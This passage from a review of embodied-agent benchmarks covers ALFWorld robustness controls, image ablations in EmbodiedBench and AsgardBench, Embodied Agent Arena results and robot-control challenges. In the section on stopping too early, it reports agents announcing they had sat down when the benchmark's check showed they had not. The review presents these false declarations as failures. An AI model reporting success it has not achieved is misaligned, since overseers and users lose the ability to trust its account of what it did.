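| Failed actions | 1.5% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.2% | 10.4% | 87.3% |
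| True hint | 9.0% | 73.9% | 77.6% | 91.8% | 36.6% | 99.3% |
| False hint | 0.0% | 34.3% | 38.8% | 61.9% | 3.0% | 64.9% |

GiGPO-7B completed 100 of the 134 games without any observation text. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tested an agent in ALFWorld's visual simulator without giving it observations or an action list, and it completed none. GiGPO-7B probably did so much better because it had an action list.

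GiGPO-7B can also manage without an accurate list. Emptying the observations lowered its score by 17 percentage points and the decoys lowered it by 8, but the two together lowered it by 68. The observations and the list could largely replace each other. When both were unreliable, GiGPO-7B did only slightly better than the version of Patrol that treated every decoy as real.

The GRPO agent depended more on its observations than GiGPO-7B did. When the observations were empty, it kept less than a third of its normal success rate, while GiGPO-7B kept about four fifths. This difference doesn't show in their normal scores. It may not hold for the two training methods in general, because Chen and Chen tested only one trained copy of each agent and ran each game once.

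With the false hint, GiGPO-7B went to the named receptacle first in every game, which is a reasonable response to a hint. Its success rate fell by 27 points, a surprisingly large drop since one wasted visit should take only a step or two out of fifty. A possible explanation is that the hint stays in the task sentence throughout the game, while the agent's record of past steps covers only the last two. The agent could go back to the receptacle once its earlier visit is no longer in the record.

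### Measuring the response to a single change

An agent's written reasoning does not reliably show what it has understood. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* includes a game in which an agent stands at an open microwave with an apple in its hand. The agent reasons that heating won't work because there is no apple in the microwave. It tries anyway, the command works, and it completes the task in 14 steps.

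Chen and Chen changed one fact in the agent's input and measured whether the agent's next action changed. They used 1,376 situations from games that the built-in expert had solved.

| Situation | Number | Change to the input | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receptacle doesn't contain the target | 400 | add the target | take it |
| The receptacle contains the target | 247 | remove the target | stop trying to take it |
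| The last action succeeded | 381 | replace the reply with "Nothing happens." | repeat the action |
| The receptacle is closed | 348 | show it open and empty | stop trying to open it |

The measure, which they call responsiveness, is

R_e = σ_e [π(A_e | x^e) − π(A_e | x)].

Here x is the original input, x^e is the edited input, and A_e is the action that the edit makes right or wrong. π is the probability that the agent chooses this action, and Chen and Chen estimated it from eight samples. σ_e is 1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. Suppose an agent never tries to take a bowl when the cabinet is empty, but does so in six of eight samples after the edit adds a bowl. Its responsiveness is 6/8 − 0 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the agent fully follows the edit, and 0 means the agent ignores it.

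GiGPO-7B averaged 0.50 when only the observation changed, 0.25 when only the list changed and 0.69 when both changed consistently. The smaller GiGPO agent relied more on the list, with scores of 0.24, 0.44 and 0.72. When only one source changes, the two contradict each other, which makes those scores harder to interpret. If the observation shows a bowl but the list has no command for taking it, an agent that follows its instructions will not try to take it. A low score for observations can therefore result from following the prompt as well as from ignoring the observation.

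The scores for consistent changes avoid this problem. GiGPO-7B averaged 0.69 over the four kinds of change, but its responsiveness to a reported failure was only 0.03, so it must have averaged about 0.91 on the other three. It usually responded correctly when a target appeared or disappeared, or when a closed cabinet turned out to be open, but it almost never repeated an action that had failed.

The same thing happened in complete games. When valid actions sometimes failed, GiGPO-7B immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. If it tries to take a bowl, fails, and goes to the sink anyway, the list of actions there won't include cleaning the bowl, which gives it another chance to notice the problem. Chen and Chen found that it usually recovered this way, taking 7.4 extra steps per game, so its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%.

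Patrol doesn't check whether its actions worked, so it never retries one that failed. A cleaning task needs three manipulations, each with a 70% chance of working, so Patrol has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of completing it. It completed 33.6% of all the unseen games. Adding a rule to repeat any action that returns "Nothing happens." brought it back to 100%.

GiGPO-7B's training may explain why it lacks such a rule. In unaltered ALFWorld games, every action on the list works, so an agent trained to choose from it has little reason to learn what to do when one fails. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the decoys and failures may simply be unfamiliar to the agents. They suggest training an agent on altered games, which would show whether experience fixes the problem.

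The study also tested only six models, all small and open, and agents that learned from demonstrations or trained without the list may use their input differently. Patrol's perfect score depends on ALFWorld's regular layouts, in which objects tend to be in the same kinds of places in every room. A script that relies on frequencies would do worse in less predictable homes.

### When images make no difference

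A vision-language model can have a similar problem if its prompt includes text about the scene. ALFWorld can supply both a camera image and a text description. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) follows an earlier study in removing the description, because a model may rely heavily on the text instead of the image.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images help by running the same models with and without them. The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four parts. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat use high-level commands such as "pick up an apple". In EB-Navigation, the agent moves towards an object in small steps, and in EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm.

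| Test | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o mini with images | GPT-4o mini without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Images made a large difference to navigation. Without them, GPT-4o fell from 55% to zero on tasks where the target started out of view. In EB-ALFRED, both models did slightly better without images. Even on the 50 tasks that describe objects by colour or shape, GPT-4o scored 52% without images and 46% with them, a difference of only three tasks.

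The agent's other inputs in EB-ALFRED explain much of this. It receives a list of 171 to 298 commands, which names the objects in the room. The command "find an apple" takes it directly to an apple. If an action fails, the simulator can return the reason, for example that the agent is already holding something. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback on a set of 50 basic tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. Removing the error messages lowered success rates more than removing the images did on the full test.

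EmbodiedBench examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures in EB-ALFRED and attributed only 4% of the errors to perception. This is weak evidence that the model sees well, because a test that a model can do equally well without images gives it few opportunities to make visual errors.

### AsgardBench: tasks that depend on what the agent sees

Tupini and colleagues at Microsoft designed AsgardBench, released in March 2026, so that agents would need images to succeed. It has 108 tasks of twelve types, nearly all in kitchens, and most types come in versions that have the same task text but need different plans. For example, a mug may be clean or dirty, empty or full of coffee, and the sink may be occupied.

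At each turn, the model writes a plan for the whole task, but the program carries out only the first step. The model then receives a new image, the image from before the action, its previous plan and a record of which actions succeeded, and must write the plan again. If it planned to put the mug straight into the coffee machine and then sees that the mug is dirty, it can add steps to wash it.

Tupini and colleagues varied the images and gave agents either the standard one-word feedback, feedback with explanations, or no feedback. The success rates here are medians, though GPT-5.2 had only one run. They left the three strongest models out of most conditions because of their cost.

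| Model | Standard feedback, no images | Standard feedback, images | Explanations, no images | Explanations, images | No feedback, no images | No feedback, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% | 76.5% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.2% | 72.5% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 71.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.9% | 68.8% | 41.4% | 66.4% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
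| Qwen3-VL-235B | 13.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 8.3% | 26.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 8.3% | 30.6% | 13.9% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 23.4% | 8.6% | 41.2% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.9% | 7.4% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 6.7% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 11.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |

With standard feedback on AsgardBench, images at least doubled the success rate of every model except the two weakest, which did slightly better without them. This result contrasts clearly with EB-ALFRED and is good evidence that a model must use the images to score high on AsgardBench.

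Claude Opus 4.5 still completed 36% of the tasks without images. Even a one-word result can reveal the state of the kitchen. For instance, if "drink" fails while the agent is holding a mug, the mug is probably empty. Some tasks may also need no visual information, since the three versions of "Turn on the television" differ only in where the objects are. Kimi-K2.5 completed 14% of the tasks with neither images nor feedback, which is a better baseline than zero for judging its 69%.

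Detailed error messages can replace images surprisingly well. Qwen3-VL completed 38% of the tasks with detailed messages and no images, compared with 32% with images and standard feedback. Detailed messages nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's success rate without images. The paper states that they helped every model, but Kimi-K2.5's score with images fell by 2.4 points, a change small enough to be noise.

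The wording of error messages can affect an agent's score, so it has to be part of a reported result. Given images in both cases, GPT-4o scored 23% with one-word feedback and 41% with feedback that explained which rule it had broken. The higher score therefore partly measures how well it follows corrections. In a summary of the work, Microsoft's researchers warn that such feedback can hide weak perception.

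Two further tests changed the images. One removed the translucent hand that normally marks a held object, and the prompt explained that held objects would appear to float. The other removed the image taken before the last action.

| Model | Standard | No hand | No previous image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | – | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | – | 78.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
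| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 24.1% | 31.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 15.7% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

All six models did worse without the hand, and GLM-4.6V's success rate fell by half. The hand, drawn onto the image, labels a fact the model would otherwise have to work out, so scores with it overstate how well these models read unaltered simulator images.

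Tupini and colleagues also tested models without the previous image. Four did worse and four did better, including both of the strongest models in the test, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that models generally do worse without it. The extra image may help some models notice what has changed and confuse others.

AsgardBench doesn't report the score of a simple script, which would be useful. A script could assume that every dish is dirty and use the success and failure signals to find out what is in the sink. The step limits would penalize unnecessary washing, but it is hard to know without a test how well the script would score.

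### Is it fair to use the action list?

The prompt contains the list and an instruction to choose from it, so an agent that does so is following instructions. Many computer programs also show users which actions are available, so choosing well from a menu is a useful skill. Chen and Chen accept that relying on the list may be harmless in practice, and they warn against using their tests to dismiss agents that rely on it.

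The list of commands doesn't reveal anything hidden. At a closed cabinet, it includes a command to open the cabinet but none to take the mug inside. In the text game, an agent could learn where the mug is from the observation just as easily as from the list.

A robot in a real kitchen, however, isn't given a list of valid commands. Before it can know that "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is possible, it has to recognize the bowl, see that the cabinet is open and know that its hand is empty. ALFWorld determines which commands are valid from a complete record of the room. Jericho, a collection of text adventure games described in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), tries each command, checks whether the game world changed and then restores a saved game. A robot can't use this method because it can't undo an action such as breaking a wine glass. Jericho treats its list of valid commands as an optional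 "handicap" that makes the games easier.

In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues found it hard to generate the list in the visual simulator without extensive hand-written rules.

Using the list of possible commands is therefore legitimate, but it limits what a score can show. GiGPO-7B's 91.8% is good evidence that it can choose the right commands from an accurate list, but poor evidence that it could work out from its own observations which commands are possible. If a system produced its own list, its mistakes in recognizing objects would lower its score. SayCan does something similar when it estimates whether each of the robot's skills will work.

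### What to report with a success rate

Chen and Chen recommend reporting every success rate alongside the score of a simple script and the agent's score on an altered version of the test. Results from image-based benchmarks suggest reporting several other numbers too.

| Control | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script | whether a fixed routine can pass the test | Patrol completes 100% of unseen ALFWorld games |
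| No action list | how much the agent depends on a menu | 37.3% with the list and 9.0% without it |
| Empty observations, decoy list, and both | which input the agent uses | GiGPO-7B scores 74.6%, 83.6% and 23.9% |
| Occasional failed actions | whether the agent checks its results | GiGPO-7B scores 87.3% but rarely retries at once |
| No images | whether a visual test requires vision | GPT-4o scores 58.0% without images and 56.3% with them on EB-ALFRED |
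| One-word feedback | how much error messages help | GPT-4o scores 23.4%, or 41.2% with explanations, on AsgardBench |

In the no-list test, the agent should at least receive the command formats and the exact names of the receptacles, and preferably some training without the list. Otherwise, the test mainly measures whether the agent can spell the commands.

Running these controls on text agents takes too little computing time to justify leaving them out. The whole LOOKOUT protocol takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on a single high-end graphics processor. Image-based tests of commercial models are more expensive, so AsgardBench has no figures for how detailed error messages affect its three strongest models.

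## Where current models fail in household tasks

In October 2026, ten current models attempted the same 40 household tasks from camera images. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and GPT-6 Astra completed 29, but no other model completed more than 13. The tasks come from ALFRED and ALFWorld and are part of the Embodied Agent Arena test suite. Huang and colleagues also recorded the agents' actions in the suite, so it is possible to trace where some of the attempts went wrong.

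### The planning tests and their results

The Arena's planning part has 157 tasks from six benchmarks. ALFRED and ALFWorld contribute 20 each, and VirtualHome contributes 21 that describe the home in symbols instead of images. Another 13, from HumanCLAW, take place in Habitat's simulated homes, where the agent has to walk up to something and, in eight tasks, sit on it. The other 83 are mostly scientific, with 73 text-based tasks from ScienceWorld and ten tasks from DiscoveryWorld, such as finding out which of three archaeological sites is the oldest.

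The agent acts by writing short Python programs, one per round. A program can contain many actions, but the model receives the resulting images only after the program finishes. In ALFRED and ALFWorld, the agent is limited to eight rounds, 120 environment steps, 320,000 tokens and twenty minutes. It therefore gets new images at most seven times before it writes its last program, whereas an agent in AsgardBench gets a new image after every action.

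Each model attempted each task once, and the original benchmark's own check decided whether it had succeeded.

| Model | ALFRED (20) | ALFWorld (20) | VirtualHome (21) | HumanCLAW (13) | ScienceWorld (73) | DiscoveryWorld (10) | All 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 14 | 20 | 3 | 64 | 10 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 | 16 | 20 | 2 | 52 | 6 | 70.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 59 | 7 | 63.7% |
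| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 43 | 3 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 4 | 17 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 38 | 4 | 44.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3 | 2 | 19 | 2 | 29 | 3 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 28 | 2 | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 1 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 19.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 19.1% |

The overall scores are a poor guide to household ability, because more than half of the tasks come from the two science benchmarks. Astra completed 16 more tasks than Gemini 4 Argon, but its whole lead comes from the science benchmarks. Of the 38 tasks that only one of the two models completed, Astra completed 27. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time, so Astra's lead is probably real, but it doesn't show that Astra is better at kitchen tasks.

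In household tasks, the clearest division is between the two leading models and all the others. Huang and colleagues instead emphasize the gap between the closed models and the three open-weight models at the bottom of the table. On ALFRED and ALFWorld combined, the open-weight models completed four or five tasks each, and three of the closed models did little better, with five, six and seven. The paper's text gives a range of four to eight for the open-weight models, but its results for the separate benchmarks add up to the lower figures.

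The results also show that the earlier ALFWorld scores depended heavily on help from the set-up. Qwen 3.5 27B solved nearly all the unseen games with the symbolic planner in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, but completed only four of the Arena's 20 ALFWorld tasks.

Forty tasks are too few to rank the models precisely. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 30, which gives a 95% interval of 60% to 86% for its success rate. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't measure how much a model varies between attempts. Huang and colleagues also used different reasoning efforts, with high for Astra and Fable, maximum for Sol, and the default for the models they reached through an API.

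### Which household tasks are hardest

The paper's appendix breaks the results down by goal. Here the ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks are combined, and the last column totals the attempts of the six lower-scoring models.

| Type of task | Tasks | Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 48 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 30 |
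| Carry an object in a container | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 24 |
| Clean and place | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 36 |
| Heat and place | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 24 |
| Cool and place | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Place two objects | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 48 |

The two leading models succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts at simple placement, but only 9 of 16 when they had to place two objects. The second object requires another search, and the agent has to keep track of what it has already delivered. The six weaker models never completed a heating or cooling task. These tasks add steps with their own preconditions, such as opening the fridge, but with so few attempts, it is hard to tell which step causes the failures.

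Few of the failures are due to impossible tasks. At least one model completed 36 of the 40 tasks within the limits, but for 20 of those, only one or two models did.

### A clean bar of soap in the wrong place

One ALFRED task asks the agent to wash a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. The simulator treats the outer bathtub and its basin as separate receptacles, and only the basin counts. DeepSeek washed the soap and put it in the outer bathtub. The simulator accepted the action, but the agent had met only one of three goal conditions. Judging by ALFRED's hot potato slice example, the conditions are probably that the soap is clean, that a bar of soap is in the basin, and that the bar in the basin is the clean one. DeepSeek used all eight rounds without correcting the mistake.

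Gemini 3.8 Flash put the soap in the same wrong place. It then checked which receptacle held the soap, picked the soap up and moved it to the basin. With two actions, it went from meeting one condition to meeting all three. Qwen 3.8 Max washed the soap a second time and then also found the right receptacle.

A person would probably consider the task done with the soap anywhere in the tub, so the mistake is partly a failure to understand the simulator's categories. But an agent can discover such a mistake by checking what is still missing from the result. This one recovery doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash usually recovers, since it completed only two of the 20 ALFRED tasks, including this one.

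### Stopping too early, or not at all

In one HumanCLAW task, the agent has to find a couch, walk up to it and sit down. Gemini 4 Argon gave the command to sit in round 43, then declared that it was seated and stopped in round 44. DeepSeek did the same by round 70. Both treated giving the command as proof that it had worked, but according to the benchmark's check, neither was seated.

All ten models failed all eight sitting tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimetres of the target and gave the command to sit in seven of them, and Astra did so in five. The check doesn't show which condition was unmet, such as the position of the body or its contact with the seat. Without a successful attempt to compare, it is hard to tell how much the models and an awkward interface each contributed to these 80 failures. The false declarations are clearer evidence of model failure, because an agent that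 is unsure whether it is seated shouldn't report that it is.

Qwen 3.5 27B made the opposite mistake when it had to walk to a potted plant. It reached the plant, with a final distance of zero, but never issued the stop command, so the attempt failed when the budget ran out. ALFWorld's text games would hide both errors because they end automatically when the goal is met.

### Looking without making progress

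Other agents use up their rounds inspecting the environment. The clearest example is a ScienceWorld task in which the agent must find an animal and take it to a particular place. DeepSeek spent three of its eight rounds looking at the environment's state without taking any steps. It also searched for the literal word "animal", which an object's name might not contain. It reached the greenhouse only in its last round of exploration and ended with 89 of its 100 environment steps unused.

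Opus 5.5 recognized that a blue jay egg counted as an animal. It selected the egg, carried it to the workshop and tried to put it down with an invalid command. The environment's reply included a valid action for moving the egg, which Opus used to finish the task. Opus took 14 environment steps and about 25,000 tokens, compared with 11 steps and 63,000 tokens for DeepSeek. Neither agent's code crashed, but DeepSeek had difficulty because it never determined from its inspections which object would meet the goal.

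Inspection helps when the result changes what the agent does next, as when checking the soap's location led to a successful recovery.

### Recovering by restoring a precondition

Code errors are much more common in some models than in others. Opus 5.5 wrote code that failed at least once in 105 of its 157 planning attempts, while Astra did so in only one attempt. Opus still completed 46% of the tasks in which its code failed (48 of 105), compared with 54% of those without an error (28 of 52). Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B completed only two of the 44 tasks in which its code failed. An early error therefore doesn't reliably predict a failed task, but models differ greatly in how well they recover.

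Opus recovered from early errors in DiscoveryWorld's archaeology task, in which the agent has to place a red flag at the oldest of three sites. To identify that site, the agent must first collect tools, then dig up artifacts and read their ages. Opus's first two programs failed before the agent had done anything in the environment. It then went back to the earliest missing precondition and collected the tools, excavated the three sites, read the ages and placed the flag in round seven. Gemini 4 Argon also recovered from an error and finished in the eighth and last round.

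DeepSeek had reached half of the maximum score by round five. Its last three programs all failed before taking another step in the environment, so it learned nothing new about the sites. To finish, it would have had to fix the code and then complete the rest of the chain. Similarly, an agent in a kitchen can't put a potato in the microwave if the door is closed or its hand is empty, and repeating the command won't help until it opens the door or picks up the potato.

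### Did the model fail, or did it run out of budget?

All eleven of Astra's failures in ALFRED and ALFWorld ended when it used up its budget, but that doesn't explain why it hadn't finished by then. The records of other attempts suggest different reasons.

| Attempt | What ended it | State at the end | Would a larger budget have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek looks for an animal | eight rounds | 89 of 100 steps unused | possibly, since it had just reached a new area |
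| Gemini 4 Argon cleans a spoon in ALFWorld | 120 steps | one of three conditions met, with no progress since step 16 | probably not |
| Gemini 4 Argon looks for a plant | two million tokens | no plant found after 73 of 101 rounds | unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon sits on a couch | its own decision to stop | 57 rounds unused | no |
| Qwen 3.5 27B walks to a plant | its budget | at the plant, without having stopped | no |

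The cause of a failure can differ from the limit that ended the run. The budget includes several limits, and raising one that the model did not reach first changes nothing. For example, more environment steps would not have helped DeepSeek, because it ran out of rounds first.

Large budgets often led only to longer failures. HumanCLAW allows 101 rounds and two million tokens, yet none of its sitting tasks succeeded. HumanCLAW's 13 tasks account for 81.7% of all the tokens that Astra used on failed planning attempts. While searching for a plant, Gemini 4 Argon turned 48 times and moved 24 times. It had to reprocess its growing record at each decision, so more than 99% of its tokens were input, and a high token count in such a run does not indicate careful thought.

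A limit of eight rounds for a whole household task gives an advantage to models that plan many actions at once over models that check the scene after each action. Checking after each action might work better in a real kitchen, where conditions can change between actions. At least one model completed 36 of the 40 household tasks, so the round limit alone can't explain most failures, but it may have kept the models that check more often from completing some tasks. Rerunning the failed attempts with twice as many rounds would test this directly.

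### Testing four abilities separately

A failed episode can combine several mistakes, so it is hard to tell which ability the model lacks. The Embodied Agent Interface, a framework from 2024, tests four abilities separately, giving the model correct inputs for each. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this framework with tasks from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

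| Ability | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | the starting state and an instruction | a formal goal |
| Splitting the goal into subgoals | the starting state and the formal goal | a series of intermediate states |
| Ordering actions | the starting state, the formal goal and the rules | a series of actions |
| Predicting effects | the starting state, the formal goal and an action | the action's preconditions and effects |

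The goals and subgoals are written in linear temporal logic, a notation that can express the order in which conditions must become true. This allows the scoring program to accept different routes to the same goal.

The program also classifies the mistakes in a plan. Suppose the goal is to wash a mug and put it in a closed cabinet.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreadable output | the plan breaks the required format |
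| Hallucinated object | the plan uses a sponge that isn't in the room |
| Missing step | the agent puts the mug in the cabinet without opening it |
| Additional step | the agent opens a cabinet that is already open |
| Wrong order | the agent tries to put the mug away before picking it up |
| Affordance violation | the agent tries to pick up the sink |

An agent can avoid all of these errors and still choose the wrong destination, as DeepSeek did with the soap. Every action then runs, but the goal is not met. The competition therefore reports how many plans run separately from how many reach the goal.

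In early tests of the framework, OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, did best, averaging 74.9% on the BEHAVIOR tasks. The competition's final results a year later, in which the team AxisTilted2 placed first, compare the entries with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received no examples or extra training.

| Measure | VirtualHome, Gemini | VirtualHome, winner | BEHAVIOR, Gemini | BEHAVIOR, winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
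| Goal matches the reference | 37.8% | 65.4% | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| Subgoals reach the goal | 71.3% | 78.7% | 59.0% | 97.0% |
| Action plan runs | 81.9% | 94.3% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Action plan reaches the goal | 67.6% | 82.6% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| Predicted rules match the reference | 45.1% | 100.0% | 58.1% | 100.0% |
| A planner can use the predicted rules | 91.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| Average of the four abilities | 61.2% | 81.7% | 73.4% | 98.5% |

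Gemini's predicted rules for VirtualHome matched the reference only 45.1% of the time, one of its lowest scores, but a planning program could use them in 91.0% of cases. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless, so the low score is weak evidence that the model misunderstood what the actions do.

Interpreting VirtualHome goals remained the hardest part even for the winner, partly because the language is ambiguous. The third-placed team, CtrlAct, pointed out that an instruction to "wash clothes" describes an activity and doesn't necessarily require the clothes to end up clean. A model loses credit if its reading differs from the reference answer, even when that reading is reasonable.

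The winning team had a larger model attempt each task and passed the scoring program's error messages back to it, up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. One of these, with only 0.6 billion parameters, reached the goal in 98.0% of BEHAVIOR's action-ordering tasks. A model that small is unlikely to contain more knowledge about kitchens than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had learned what this simulator and its scoring program require, and the result doesn't show that it could plan under other rules.

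Bao and colleagues attribute many failures to a mismatch between human instructions and simulators. People say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning that the agent must walk to the fridge, open it and have a free hand. The second-placed team, SingaX, used a language model to turn past errors into written reminders, such as to open closed containers before using them. This improved its results without any training, which suggests that the original models could apply such rules but often didn't without a reminder.

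How well reinforcement learning works evidently depends on the method and the environment. A simple form of it made CtrlAct's plans worse, but GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, worked well in ALFWorld. Bao and colleagues suggest, as a lesson from the competition, that simple reinforcement learning struggles with physical tasks, but this seems too broad because it rests on the CtrlAct result.

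The framework also doesn't test whether a model can find objects or notice when it has dropped one. The model receives a complete list of the objects and their relations, and every valid action succeeds.

### Larger homes with limited reach

*ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes two simplifications in ALFWorld's text games, the single room and one-step travel to any receptacle. Its tasks are set in ProcTHOR's generated houses, which have up to ten rooms, and have a text version and a camera version. The agent can go to a nearby object, through a door or to the edge of the area it can currently reach. In the strictest setting, its reach is 1.5 metres.

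In a test of 12 open language models on 3,600 tasks in 50 simulated houses, the best success rate was 81.19% when the agent had full information and could move instantly to anything. With partial information and limited reach, the best rate was 19.12%. Larger models did better, but Qwen2.5's success rate rose from 6.22% at seven billion parameters to only 29.27% at 72 billion. These models are now old, so the drop between the two conditions is more informative than the scores themselves.

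The drop has at least two causes. The agent has to explore and remember the layout, which tests the model, but it also has to spend steps walking while the limit stays at 50. Getting around took up 53.5% of actions with instant movement and 76.2% with a reach of 1.5 metres. An agent that used all 50 steps in those proportions would have about 23 left for handling objects in the first case and 12 in the second, so some agents may have understood the task but run out of steps. Giving agents extra steps in proportion to walking distance would help separate the two causes.

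With a reach of 1.5 metres, the share of actions agents spent moving around rose slightly, from 76.2% to 79.0%, when they had a map of the places they had already visited, even though the map let them return to those places directly. The agents may have used the map to explore more, or they may have moved back and forth between places they knew.

Wang and colleagues compared models that use images with models that received a perfect text list of the objects in view. The image models succeeded in 21.69% of tasks and the text models in 19.66%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that vision-language models reason better about space. A two-point difference between different models is weak evidence of this, but the text models' low success rate suggests that perfect object recognition would not solve the problem.

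### Cooking a whole meal

Tasks in *CookBench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) average 120 high-level actions, compared with about 12 for a typical ALFRED task. The benchmark runs in a commercial cooking game, and its recipes specify quantities and times. Lemon chicken, for example, calls for 50 millilitres of olive oil and 60 seconds of frying before the chicken goes into a baking tray. The benchmark has 131 tasks with one dish and 4,446 with several.

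Length alone makes a task much harder. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete 12 steps without an error in 89% of attempts, but 120 steps in only 30%. Cooking also involves many actions that can't be undone, such as cutting a lemon.

An agent cooking several dishes also has to decide what to do while waiting, which rarely comes up in ALFWorld. It could chop vegetables while the chicken fries, as long as it remembers to return to the chicken. Some tasks test this by having the customer order all the dishes at once, so the agent can plan the whole meal. In others, the orders arrive one after another, and the agent has to fit each new dish into work already under way.

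In CookBench, the game scores each finished dish on a five-point scale and lists specific faults, such as bad cutting technique. This is more informative than ALFWorld's pass-or-fail result, because an overcooked meal and an empty plate get different scores. But it also means a CookBench score can't be compared with a success rate.

Cai and colleagues found that leading models had trouble tracking the state of the kitchen, remembering earlier steps, scheduling work and applying physical common sense. They judged that no existing system could complete the cooking stage alone, so a person took part in the tests. The results show weaknesses in how 2025 models plan, but they don't include a success rate for an agent cooking without help.

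## When the model must also control a robot's body

In ALFRED or ALFWorld, an agent that has taken a dish to the right place issues one command, and the simulator puts the dish down. GPT-6 Astra completed seven of eight simple placement tasks this way in the Embodied Agent Arena. The Galaxea R1Pro, the two-armed robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, has no such command. It needs a new set of 23 numbers 30 times a second: three for its base, four for its torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. People who steered the robot through the challenge's tasks took 352 seconds per task on average, or about 10,500 sets of numbers.

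### What "put the dish in the rack" contains

The robot first has to locate the dish. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of the R1Pro in OmniGibson, the simulator behind the challenge. When their tools estimated positions from pixels, grasps missed by centimetres. Positions calculated from simulated depth images were never off by more than about a thousandth of a millimetre in 3,598 samples, an accuracy that real depth cameras can't match.

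Next, the robot has to move its base to a spot from which the arm can reach the dish. Long movements made the R1Pro fall over, so the team limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second and stopped any movement in which the measured speed didn't match the commanded speed.

The set-up did not measure contact or force, so Astra had to judge from the images and the position of the fingers whether the gripper was holding anything. The team's other controller, a trained policy, treats a grasp as missed if the gripper closes completely when it should be holding something, and the gripper then has to open again. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, an object visible between the fingers may not be secure, and a better sign is whether it moves with the hand.

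A firm grip can also be wrong for carrying and releasing an object. A robot that holds a plate flat by its rim may carry it safely to the dishwasher but then be unable to stand it upright in the rack. Larchenko and colleagues give the example of a knife that the robot has to regrasp by the handle instead of the blade.

Finally, the robot has to check the result and correct it if the dish has slipped. In Chen and Chen's altered ALFWorld games, repeating a failed action was enough because the failures were random, but the cause of a physical failure often remains on the next attempt. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a test with a real robot making pour-over coffee. After failures at two filter-handling steps, the robot's policy recovered by trying again in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added component that used the record of what had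 just happened, it recovered in 94 and 82.

### Skills, control code and trained policies

A language model can leave much of the work of controlling a robot to other programs. If the robot has a library of ready-made skills, the model only has to choose a skill and a target, such as "pick" and a particular mug. SayCan worked this way in 2022.

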